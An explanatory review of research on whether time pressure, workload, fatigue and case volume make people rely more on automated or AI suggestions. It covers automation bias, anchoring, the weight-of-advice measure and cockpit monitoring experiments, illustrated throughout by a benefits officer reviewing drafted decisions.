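# How time pressure, workload and fatigue affect reliance on presented suggestions

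## What is measured when people rely on a suggestion under pressure

A presented suggestion is any proposed answer that a person sees before making the final decision. It may be a number, an alert, a risk flag, a recommendation or a finished draft. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much a number people have just seen influences their own estimates. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, took up a similar question about automated systems in aviation and later in medicine. A narrower question is whether people rely on a suggestion more, and catch fewer of its errors, when they are short of time, busy with something else, tired or facing a long queue of cases.

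A benefits officer might open a claim for housing support and find that software has already drafted a refusal stating that the claimant's savings exceed the limit. The forty-page file includes a bank letter showing that the claimant spent the savings and closed the account in March. The officer has about six minutes to either sign the draft or read the file and work out the answer herself. High-volume adjudicators are officials and reviewers like her who decide many individual cases under a quota, target or backlog.

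If she signs, she makes a commission error by following a wrong suggestion. She makes an omission error if the claimant was also entitled to a disability supplement but she never checked because no alert about it appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* recorded both errors in an experiment with software that warns clinicians about unsafe prescriptions. Participants acted on incorrect alerts and missed prescribing errors for which the software gave no alert. Either error can come from automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the cue is "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

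Automation complacency concerns how often a person checks. If one draft in ten contains an error and the officer opens the bank papers in one file out of fifty, she is probably checking less often than the error rate warrants, and she will miss most of the faulty drafts.

Anchoring is the pull of a value seen or thought of first on a later estimate, whether or not the value came from a machine. For example, an officer who would have calculated an overpayment of £600 on her own might calculate £900 after seeing a draft that puts it at £1,200. One prominent explanation, summarised in *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia*, is that people start from the anchor, adjust until the value seems plausible, and tend to stop too soon. Adjusting takes effort, so anything that reduces the effort people can make should leave their final answer nearer the anchor. This is one of the main theoretical reasons to expect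 pressure to matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring on machine output as a facet of automation bias, but the two are worth distinguishing because an officer can read the whole file and still be anchored.

### Four kinds of pressure

Researchers use "pressure" for at least four conditions: a time limit, simultaneous tasks, fatigue and case volume.

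Time pressure means having less time than a person would choose to take, whether because of a limit, a visible timer or a quota. Experiments differ a good deal in how they impose it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to solve logic puzzles about medicines for imaginary aliens, with a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. At zero the timer turned red and kept counting into negative numbers, but nobody had to stop. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathology staff a ten-second countdown to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image, and restricted what they could do on the screen once the countdown ended.

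Cognitive load is the demand that other tasks, interruptions or complex material place on attention and working memory. An officer who answers the telephone while reviewing drafts may lose her place in every file, even if she has the whole afternoon to review them. Human-factors researchers have linked automation bias mainly to people doing several things at once, though it also occurs in people with a single task. Fatigue is a change in the reader's own state. Reading page 31 takes more effort after a night without sleep, or in the sixth hour of a session, than it would if the reader were rested, even with no deadline or second task.

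A high case volume can create time pressure without a limit on any single case. An officer with eighty files to finish in a week decides how long to spend on each, but extra time on one leaves less for the others or for her evening. Judges and patent examiners ordinarily work under quotas and caseloads like this. They also get hundreds of chances to learn how often the suggestions are right, whereas a laboratory participant may see only twenty. Rosbach and colleagues concede that time constraints in clinics typically come from high case volumes rather than fixed countdowns, so their participants may not have behaved as they would at work.

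Some researchers assume that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a measure of how far people rely on AI tools in a piece of work. To validate it, the researchers gave 20 people one hour for a programming task and another 20 people four hours, and tested whether the score was higher in the one-hour group, citing "robust evidence" that it should be. Rosbach and colleagues, however, describe the findings as mixed, with some experimenters seeing more dependence on automation when time was short and others seeing less. A score validated in this way is weak evidence that time pressure raises reliance, because the validation assumed that it does.

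### Rates and weights

The usual measure for yes-or-no decisions is the overreliance rate, the share of wrong or inferior suggestions that a person's final answer matches. Say the officer reviews 100 drafts, of which 20 are wrong, and signs 9 of those 20. Her overreliance rate is 9/20, or 45%. Her detection rate, the share of errors she catches, is 11/20, or 55%. The two rates add up to 100% only if every departure from a wrong draft counts as catching the error. An officer who replaces one bad ground for refusal with another has neither matched the draft nor found the right answer. Detection rates can also cover omission errors, where there is no wrong suggestion to match.

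An automation bias rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7%. They took the 38 cases in which someone who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI output, and divided them by all 560 estimates made with AI, including the many in which the AI was right. Calculated the same way, the officer's rate would be at most 9% instead of 45%.

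A person's overall rate of agreement with suggestions is even less informative. The officer who signs all 80 good drafts and 9 of the 20 bad ones appears in the office's log as approving 89 out of 100, and so does a colleague who signs all 20 bad drafts but rejects 11 good ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific work, likewise argues that a bare record of whether people accepted or rejected the systems' output cannot distinguish real review from rubber-stamping.

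For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 for no movement to 1 for full adoption. In an example from *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, someone guesses that Paris is 400 km from Amsterdam, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km, which gives 50/100, or 0.5. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those who sounded good. Moving halfway is often the rational choice, because the average of two independent and well-meant estimates is usually more accurate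 than either. By this standard, most people take too little advice, and being pushed to take more would not necessarily hurt them.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can give very large weights when the two are close. For example, a first guess of 400, advice of 402 and a final answer of 410 give a weight of 5. Many researchers reduce such values to 1. The sleep study used absolute differences, so a person who moved from 400 km to 350 km, away from the advice, would also score 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that stays between 0 and 1, but it also ignores direction and would give that person 0.25.

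*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats a warning from Soll and Larrick that a middling mean can come from a mixture of strategies, with some people keeping their own answer and others copying the advice. A rise in the mean from 0.4 to 0.5 under pressure could therefore mean that everyone relies on the advice slightly more, or that one person in ten has gone from ignoring it to copying it.

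### Why agreement with wrong advice can rise

An overreliance rate cannot, on its own, show why people's answers match wrong suggestions. Suppose that officers' answers match 40% of wrong drafts when they have ample time and 55% when they are rushed. When rushed, they may trust the drafts more, or they may trust them the same amount but check them less. Or their trust and their checking may both be unchanged, while haste makes them worse at finding the right answer, so that more of their own mistakes happen to match those in the drafts. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and they point out that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce workload.

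Much of the measured agreement with a wrong suggestion can be coincidence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. When a wrong label from GPT-4 appeared next to an item, tutors gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time and online participants 76%. Without a label, they made the same errors 52% and 54% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, anyone who answered such an item wrong automatically agreed with the AI. The label added about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for online participants, so most of the raw overreliance reflected errors that people also made without it.

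Time pressure can increase the baseline error that people make without AI. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, participants working without AI misjudged the share of tumour cells by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they had no time limit and 15.3 points when they had ten seconds.

A control group that sees no suggestion shows how often officers make the same error without it. The figures below are invented and give the share of officers whose final answer matches the error in a wrong draft.

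| Condition | Draft hidden | Draft shown | Added by the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample time | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Rushed, version A | 20% | 55% | 35 points |
| Rushed, version B | 35% | 55% | 20 points |

An experimenter who looked only at the "draft shown" column would report the same 15-point rise in both versions. In version A, the rushed officers do as well on their own as before, but the draft influences them more. In version B, they do worse on their own, and the draft still overturns 20 right answers. That is 20 out of 65 (31%) when they are rushed, compared with 20 out of 80 (25%) when they are not, so whether the draft's influence has grown in version B depends on whether one compares the number or the proportion of right answers overturned.

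Recording a person's first answer lets the experimenter see whether a suggestion changed it, rather than infer this from group averages. In an advice-after design, the person answers, sees the suggestion, and may then revise. In an advice-first design, the person sees the suggestion from the start. When first answers are recorded, the experimenter can set aside those that already matched the advice, since *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that these cases show nothing about reliance. The remaining cases fall into four patterns: a person who was right can reject or accept wrong advice, and a person who was wrong can accept or reject correct advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same restriction by defining the reliance level as the probability that the final choice follows the AI, given that the AI's answer and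 the person's own answer differ.

Asking people to answer before they see the advice makes the task less realistic. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used this procedure. The benefits officer normally sees the draft before she decides, so making her write down an answer first would force her to do the work that the draft might let her skip. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones. But no group in their experiment estimated twice without AI, so some of the changes in the estimates may be ordinary inconsistency from one sitting to the next.

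Neither method separates trust from checking. To separate them, researchers have to record whether the officer opened the bank letter and how long she spent on it, and ask her how often she thinks the drafts are right.

### When relying more is sensible

Now suppose the drafts are right in 90% of claims. Working alone, the officer is right 95% of the time with half an hour per file and 70% of the time with six minutes. She should therefore get more claims right by ignoring the drafts than by signing them all when she has half an hour. But with six minutes, signing every draft would produce 90 correct decisions in 100, compared with 70 if she relied on her own judgement. Claimants as a group would get more correct decisions, even though her overreliance rate would be 100% and her detection rate zero. Swaroop and colleagues similarly argue that following correct advice saves valuable time,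 and that designers should encourage it when a system is likely to be right.

So a rise in reliance under pressure is not in itself an error. Reliance gets worse when people follow the suggestion in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues separate from following it too often or too seldom. Consider 100 claims in which the officer and the draft disagree, with the draft right in 70 and the officer right in 30. If she follows the draft in 70 claims picked at random, she gets 58 right (49 by following and 9 by refusing). If she follows it in the 70 where it is right, she gets all 100. She relies on the draft equally often both times, and Guo and colleagues call the 42-claim difference discrimination loss. If she follows every draft, she gets 70 right, which is 12 more than if she cannot tell good drafts from bad and picks 70 at random, but 30 fewer than if she sorts them perfectly.

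*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in fields including medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they switched so rarely that they were right in about 52% of the disagreements. Always deferring to the AI would have been right in about 62%. A deadline that pushed these people towards the AI could well have raised their accuracy.

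This success is uncomfortable for the benefits office. An officer who signs every draft is 90% accurate, the same as the drafts without her review, and the 10% that are wrong include the draft for the claimant with the closed savings account.

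## Memory load and haste in numerical estimates

If adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, people should adjust less when something else occupies their attention. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, tested this with questions such as the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Few people know the answer, but many know that water boils at 100°C at sea level and at a lower temperature on a mountain, so they start from 100°C and adjust down. Psychologists call 100°C a self-generated anchor because people think of it themselves.

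Epley and Gilovich first found that people stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible. For example, someone who finds any value from 70°C to 90°C plausible will stop near 90°C when adjusting down from 100°C, although the middle of that range is 80°C.

People stopped adjusting sooner when they had to keep a string of eight letters in mind while they answered. They moved on average 72% of the way from the anchor to the correct answer, compared with 101% without the letters. On a question with an anchor of 100 and a correct answer of 50, they would answer 64 instead of about 50. Moderately drunk participants also adjusted less, and those more motivated to be accurate adjusted more.

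In most anchoring experiments, however, the experimenter supplies the anchor, for example by asking whether the population of Chicago is more or less than 200,000 before asking for an estimate. In *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, Langeborg and Eriksson (2016) summarise the results as showing that load, alcohol and motivation did not influence answers in this standard task.

### Why the source of the anchor matters

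A draft decision is a supplied anchor, because the person reviewing it did not think of the figure herself. A benefits officer who opens a file and sees an overpayment of £1,200 is given her starting point. If the draft were hidden and she started from a similar claim she remembered, knowing that this one must be somewhat smaller, she would be using a self-generated anchor.

Epley and Gilovich's *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001) introduced the distinction between anchors people generate themselves and anchors they are given. When participants described how they had reached their answers, they mentioned adjusting only if the anchor was their own. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) explained that people adjust from a value they know to be wrong but close, and not from an uncertain value that someone else gives them. Most drafts give the officer an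 uncertain value, since a figure like £1,200 may well be right.

Supplied anchors must then influence estimates in some other way. One proposal is that comparing the answer with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. An officer who asks herself whether £1,200 is about right may think first of the undeclared income and only later of the weeks when the claimant was entitled to the full amount. A second task should make no difference if the facts that fit the anchor come to mind automatically, but it could even weaken the anchor's effect if finding them takes effort.

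Simmons et al. (2010) defended adjustment as an explanation for supplied anchors too. They argued that people adjust from these anchors but often do not know in which direction to adjust. If two officers think harder about the £1,200 and one moves to £1,000 while the other moves to £1,400, their average stays the same, and an experimenter who looked only at averages would conclude that the extra thought had no effect. Paying participants for accuracy reduced anchoring more when Simmons and colleagues told them whether the true value was above or below the anchor. If they are right, a deadline could considerably affect the estimate of an officer who has already noticed that the draft is too high because it counts the same month twice, but have very little effect on the estimate of a colleague who does not know whether the draft is too high or too low.

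### Loading people while supplying the anchor

Blankenship, Wegener and colleagues (2008), in *Elaboration and consequences of anchored estimates*, argued that people can reach the same anchored estimate with a lot of thought or very little. Cognitive load might therefore leave the first estimate unchanged but shorten the anchor's influence, because judgements reached with little thought tend to fade sooner and are easier to change. The researchers combined a supplied anchor with a cognitive load and a one-week delay. According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, a student-journal article that summarises the experiment, anchoring was stronger in immediate judgements than in those made a week later.

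The suggested £1,200 will influence an officer who signs the decision the same morning, however that influence arose. The delay matters if the claimant asks for a reconsideration and the file comes back to the officer the following week. She may then drop the figure more easily if she was busy the first time and hardly thought about it than if she studied the draft closely and found reasons to agree with it.

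Langeborg and Eriksson tested the immediate effect more directly. They asked 144 students in Sweden to answer general-knowledge questions and to estimate the ages of men in photographs and the number of items (such as nails or beads) in a glass container. Each anchor was 30% above or 30% below the true value. Before half of the questions, the students saw eight consonants for seven seconds and had to remember them until they had given their estimate.

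The anchors had a large influence. On the general-knowledge questions, estimates averaged 117% of the true value after a high anchor and 74% after a low one. That 43-point gap is about 72% of the 60-point gap between the anchors. The shares were about 33% for the containers and 28% for the ages. Greater reliance on the anchors would have widened the gaps while students were remembering consonants, but Langeborg and Eriksson found no such effect in any of the three tasks.

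Remembering eight consonants lowered the container estimates from 73% to 68% of the true number, so the load was heavy enough to affect people's answers in that task, but it did not change the influence of the anchor. The load had no overall effect on the other two tasks, where the null result is less convincing because the load may have been too light.

Langeborg and Eriksson also told one group that the anchors were random and another that they came from an expert whose earlier answers had been close to the truth. Anchoring was not detectably stronger in the expert group. This is surprising because people in the advice experiments pooled by Bailey and colleagues moved further towards advisers who sounded good. The absence of a load effect was also not limited to anchors that people had been told were random.

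### Attempts to repeat the original result

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect of load on self-generated anchors. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated parts of Epley and Gilovich's work in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*. People's estimates still leaned towards the anchors, but how far they leaned did not depend on memory load, a warning about anchoring, or how much people enjoyed effortful thinking. This was true for both self-generated and supplied anchors.

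FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online record of replications, classifies that work as mixed. It also lists a failed replication by Kroworsch and colleagues (2021), who found evidence that a warning does not change adjustment from self-generated anchors.

So it is doubtful whether load affects even the anchors for which Epley and Gilovich reported an effect. There is less disagreement about supplied anchors, since neither the original experiments nor the replication nor the Swedish study found that load made people rely on them more. An officer trying to remember a telephone message while she reads the draft may make more mistakes for other reasons, but these experiments give little reason to think that the £1,200 figure will influence her more.

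### When another step costs time

Deadlines and quotas limit people's time rather than their attention, and fewer researchers have tested how they affect anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) discusses five earlier publications relevant to the question, including work by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, who argue that anchoring occurs because people adjust their estimates in small steps and stop when the improvement from another step wouldn't justify the time it takes. They call this resource-rational, meaning that it makes the best use of limited time and mental effort.

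A simplified formula shows how the account works:

estimate after n steps = T + (A − T)(1 − k)^n

A is the anchor, T is the answer the person would reach with unlimited time, and k is the share of the remaining gap that each step closes. With an anchor of 100, a T of 40 and a k of 0.3, the first step closes 30% of the 60-unit gap and lowers the estimate to 82. Each later step moves the estimate less because the remaining gap is smaller.

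| Steps taken | Estimate | Change from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 82.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 69.4 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 60.6 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 50.1 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 47.1 | 3.0 |

Suppose this person values the time for one step as much as 4 units of accuracy. She takes the fifth step because it removes 4.3 units of error, but the sixth would remove only 3.0, so she stops after five with an estimate of about 50. If a growing queue of cases raises the value of that time to 10 units, the third step is no longer worthwhile, and she stops after two with an estimate of about 69. This estimate is much closer to the anchor because she values her time more, not because she has become more gullible or less careful.

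This illustration, which is not fitted to data, assumes that every step goes in the right direction and closes the same share of the gap. In the full model, people try random changes and tend to keep the ones that make the estimate more plausible, so some steps go the wrong way. Lieder and colleagues fitted the full model to Epley and Gilovich's memory-load results and estimated 60 steps for people with nothing to remember and 14 for people under load. They did not observe these steps but inferred their number by matching the model to people's answers, and the later failure to replicate the load effect makes the estimates harder to rely on.

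Lieder and colleagues also tested the prediction experimentally. Participants could spend as long as they liked on each estimate, but faced varying penalties for time and for errors. They adjusted less when the penalty for time was high, both from their own anchors and from supplied ones. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from the usual anchoring experiments that the result may not be anchoring. But the task resembles office work more closely than a countdown does in one respect, because an officer with eighty files also decides when to stop working on each one.

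The remaining evidence that Röseler and colleagues discuss is mixed:

- Yik and colleagues (2019) asked people to infer the feelings of characters in stories, and found stronger anchoring when there was a time limit, but the anchors were not numbers.
- Zong and Guo (2022) supplied prices as anchors and found no difference between consumers who were under time pressure and those who were not.
- Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen (2006) found that numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice influenced probability estimates only under time pressure. A later team could not reproduce the influence of such numbers even with the time pressure.
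- Bergman and colleagues (2010) linked anchoring to cognitive ability but did not vary or measure time.

Epley, Keysar and colleagues found that people judging how someone else would see a situation started from their own view and adjusted, and that their answers stayed closer to that view under time pressure. This fits the idea that haste cuts adjustment short, but we can infer little about drafts from it because people generated the starting point themselves.

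### Time limits with a supplied anchor

Röseler and colleagues then ran four preregistered studies of their own, with 898 participants in total, and found no effect of time in any of them. Each study supplied an anchor. They conclude that researchers should discard the current version of the insufficient-adjustment model, in which people move from the anchor in one direction and stop too early. They still think some model of adjustment is the best hope for explaining anchoring.

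The second and third studies are less informative. In the second, 290 participants had between 4 and 22 seconds to mark the distance between two cities on a line. Their estimates showed no pull towards the anchor that a deadline could have strengthened. On average, they moved 129% of the way from the anchor to the true distance, so they overshot. They also could not click until the last two seconds, so everyone had to respond in the same short window however long they had been thinking. In the third, participants saw a grid of letters for two seconds and then chose between the correct count of one letter and a wrong count nearer the anchor. The anchor had no reliable influence there either.

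In the remaining two studies, the first and fourth, anchors did influence people's estimates. The fourth used standard general-knowledge questions with a time limit on each. The first asked 180 people to estimate the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint of either half or double the true length. The hint also stated whether the river was longer or shorter than that figure, so participants knew which way to adjust. The explanation that Simmons and colleagues gave for earlier null results therefore doesn't apply to this study.

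Half of the participants in the river study had two minutes to estimate the lengths of 30 rivers, and the others had no time limit. Only the estimates for the first six rivers were analyzed, though the participants didn't know this. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low anchors by an average of 1,629 km in the rushed group and 1,507 km in the unhurried group. The difference between the groups is small and could easily be due to chance, but the confidence interval also allows for an increase in anchoring of about a third under time pressure.

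Another problem is that many people in the rushed group seem to have dealt with the time limit by skipping rivers rather than by thinking less about each one. An officer with a quota usually cannot leave half of her files unanswered. The unhurried group took a median of 266 seconds, and nearly all of them answered all 30 questions, which is about nine seconds per river. The rushed group took a median of 124 seconds, but most of them completed only 12 to 17 rivers, or roughly seven to ten seconds each. Their own reports are consistent with this, because they felt much more time pressure than the unhurried group but did not say that they had hurried more.

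Röseler and colleagues raise two other difficulties. Some people may respond to a deadline by adjusting faster instead of stopping earlier. The theory also does not specify how long adjustment takes. If people finish within a couple of seconds, giving them four seconds or twenty-two will make no difference.

None of the earlier time experiments they list involved judges or public managers, and their own participants were volunteers estimating distances, letter counts and general facts. But they cite work by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which random numbers influenced judges' decisions, so supplied anchors can affect professionals as well as students. It is a separate question whether judges stay closer to such numbers when the court list is long.

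Unlike a question about a river, a case file also contains information that a person can find with more time. Someone who does not know the length of the Volga after five seconds will probably not know it after fifty, because she can only think harder about what she already remembers. The benefits officer can find out that the savings account is closed, but only by reaching the bank letter in a forty-page file. If six minutes is too short for that, she has no reason to move away from the draft, however good she is at adjusting.

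## Monitoring an automated system while doing other tasks

An officer with plenty of time can still miss the bank letter if a second task keeps her from looking for it. Much of the research on this comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, where people monitor an automated system while doing other work by hand.

### Three tasks in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the first, participants did three tasks at once during four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Software handled gauge faults, and participants had to step in only when it missed one.

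Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe the procedure in more detail. A pointer on one of the gauges moved away from its normal position 16 times every ten minutes. If the software detected the fault, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. If it did not, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the fault and press a key. After ten seconds the pointer returned to normal by itself, so participants might never learn that they had missed a fault.

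For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5%) for half of these people and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. People in the constant group detected 33% of the faults that the software missed, compared with 82% in the varying group. The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected nearly all the faults whether reliability was constant or varying.

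Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose software missed almost half of all faults were about as inattentive as people whose software missed one in eight, which suggests that the problem was not simply too much trust in good software. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view that people form when they first meet something and strengthen each time they meet it again in the same form. Such a view has less chance to become fixed when the software's performance keeps changing.

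The reported rates can also be used to roughly estimate how many faults the person and the software caught in total. This estimate assumes that everyone in the constant group detected 33% of the faults the software missed, and everyone in the varying group 82%.

| Software | Caught by software, of 16 | Caught by person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% reliable | 14 | 0.7 | 14.7 (92%) |
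| Constant, 56.25% reliable | 9 | 2.3 | 11.3 (71%) |
| Varying, average of both levels | 11.5 | 3.7 | 15.2 (95%) |

On these figures, attentive people with mediocre software did at least as well as inattentive people with good software. The researchers switched the software off without warning for the last 20 minutes of the experiment. The constant group then detected more faults than before, but still fewer than the varying group.

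### One failure, or two in two hours

Automation that misses at least two faults every ten minutes would not stay in use for long in a real cockpit, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a session. About half of the people doing all three tasks noticed the failure, and fewer noticed when it came late in the session than when it came early. The timing made no difference for people who only watched the gauges.

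An earlier experiment, Thackray and Touchstone's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), found almost no sign of complacency. Forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen always showed 16 aircraft, and students had to notice when two on the same flight path had the same altitude. This was hard because they had to compare numbers across the display. Half of the students had an alert that pointed out such pairs, but it missed 2 of the 24, one in the first half hour and one near the end. Students with the alert found these two pairs 35 times out of 40, and students without it found them 36 times out of 40.

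The alert slowed students down at first. Those who had it took an average of 28 seconds to find the first missed pair, against 14 seconds for those without it. The students without an alert got slower as they tired, and by the end of the session the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the opposite pattern, with reliance on the alert growing over the two hours.

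These students had no separate manual task, which fits the later finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. But other features of the experiment would also have helped them. They had to look out for broken altitude readings, which gave them a reason to keep checking the altitudes even while the alert was working. Thackray and Touchstone had told them that backing up the alert was an important part of the job, and suspected that they took this seriously. Each pair also stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, while participants in the cockpit simulation had ten. A student who needed 28 seconds would have missed the pair under that limit, so the experiments' results may differ partly because of how long the evidence lasted.

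### Where the attention goes

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey brought such findings together in an account based on attention. A person with three tasks can't watch them all at once. The target visibly drifts away if she neglects the joystick, but usually nothing happens if she neglects the gauges, because the software deals with any fault. She therefore gives more attention to the manual tasks and checks the gauges less often, and she has less reason to change this the longer the software seems to behave consistently. When the software does miss a fault, the pointer may be back in place before she next looks. Complacency in this sense can develop even while she works as hard as she did at the start.

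How often she looks at the gauges could greatly affect how many faults she catches. Suppose she looks at regular intervals and always notices a pointer that is out of place. Since a fault lasts ten seconds, she will catch a third of them if she looks every 30 seconds and about 83% if she looks every 12 seconds. Those figures are close to the rates in the constant and varying groups, respectively, though real people look less regularly and sometimes look without noticing a fault.

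A glance every 30 seconds may be reasonable for someone with two other jobs to do. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing faults does not prove complacency, because even a person who divides her attention optimally will miss some brief signals. To prove complacency, one has to show that she looked less often than she should have. The 1993 experiment provides some evidence of this. The worse software left people seven faults to find every ten minutes and the better software left two, yet the two groups found about the same share. A glance every 30 seconds was probably not right for both.

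Another experiment in the 1992 report provided direct evidence that automating one task frees effort for the rest. Software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. People tracked the target more accurately when the software was handling the gauges or the fuel, and they reacted faster to the gauges when it was handling one of the other tasks. These benefits generally shrank with practice. But people noticed only 25% to 50% of the small irregularities that the researchers had built into the automated task.

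Distraction by other work is also a common problem in real cockpits. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from an American aviation reporting system. The most common error was a failure to monitor, and the most common reason for that was distraction by another task. Gawron's example is the crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami in 1972, when the crew were so occupied with a landing-gear light that they did not notice the aircraft losing height. Incident reports cannot show how often distracted crews still monitor well, because people don't file reports when that happens.

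The results on the other two tasks fit the account less well. If people in the constant group had moved their effort from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel pumps, they should have done better at those tasks than people in the varying group. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in either task. They saw this as a good sign because it meant the varying group had not detected more faults by neglecting its other work. But it is then unclear what the constant group did with the attention it saved. Perhaps a glance at a gauge takes so little time that skipping it hardly improves tracking.

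Monitoring performance also differs between people. Gawron describes a 2001 study in which Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then a similar set of three tasks. Students who scored high on "complacency potential" were worse at monitoring the automated system. They were also worse at tracking, so their poorer monitoring was not offset by better manual work. They reported more everyday lapses too, such as failing to notice road signs.

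### An objection to the word

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of a concept that sounds scientific but explains little. They argued that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into things that researchers can measure. No observation can prove these concepts wrong, and people easily apply them to situations they were never meant for. For example, a manager may say that an officer signed a bad draft because she was complacent, when his only evidence of her complacency may be that she signed it.

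Dekker made the same complaint about the attention account in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). He argued that linking complacency to biased attention and then to a loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them) does not help if the only evidence for each is the same mistake. He also thought the vocabulary did harm outside the laboratory, because investigators and courts now accuse pilots and others of having "lost" their situation awareness, as if that were a cause.

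Other human-factors researchers defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust, three concepts that had drawn the same criticism. They argued that researchers can define these concepts in measurable terms and have done so in many experiments. This defense works for complacency only if researchers measure checking separately from the errors that complacency is supposed to explain. The 1993 finding of a difference between people with three tasks and people with one holds whether or not the difference is called complacency.

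Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that what looks like complacency often comes from how people decide under uncertainty, and that a person's use of a computer's help depends on the particular case, the person's skills and the tool's design. An officer might check every draft about savings, where she has seen mistakes, but approve drafts about rent without checking them, so her average rate of checking would not describe how she treats either kind.

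### Later experiments

Researchers have repeated the basic finding with variations, though their results differ on how the level of reliability affects monitoring. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who monitored by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people who were not pilots, and again found more complacency when reliability was high and constant. The original experiment may have found no difference between 87.5% and 56.25% reliability partly because its groups were small.

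If steady automation encourages people to stop monitoring, occasionally giving them the task back might help. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* tested this with 54 students and automation that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable. Students detected more malfunctions, and responded to them faster, when tasks shifted between them and the software during the session.

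Unlike in the experiments above, people in a series of experiments by Riley (1996), which Gawron also reviews, could choose whether to use the automation. They had to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting over to software. About 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high. This is a more direct sign that busy people rely more on automation, though half of them still did the sorting themselves. The share who used the software did not fall after it had failed.

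Later researchers studied aids that diagnose faults. A diagnosis is much closer to a draft decision than a gauge reading is. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When something went wrong, an aid named the cause, and some versions also recommended a repair or offered to carry it out. Participants had two side tasks at the same time, one of which was to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on between two and four readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could therefore measure whether people looked at the evidence before accepting the aid's proposal. The 1993 experiment had no separate measure of checking.

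In two earlier studies with this kind of simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the automated aid. Most of them had not checked the diagnosis fully, so they had no conflicting evidence to weigh. People who had never seen the aid fail checked less. Only a minority of those who had looked at all the necessary readings made the error.

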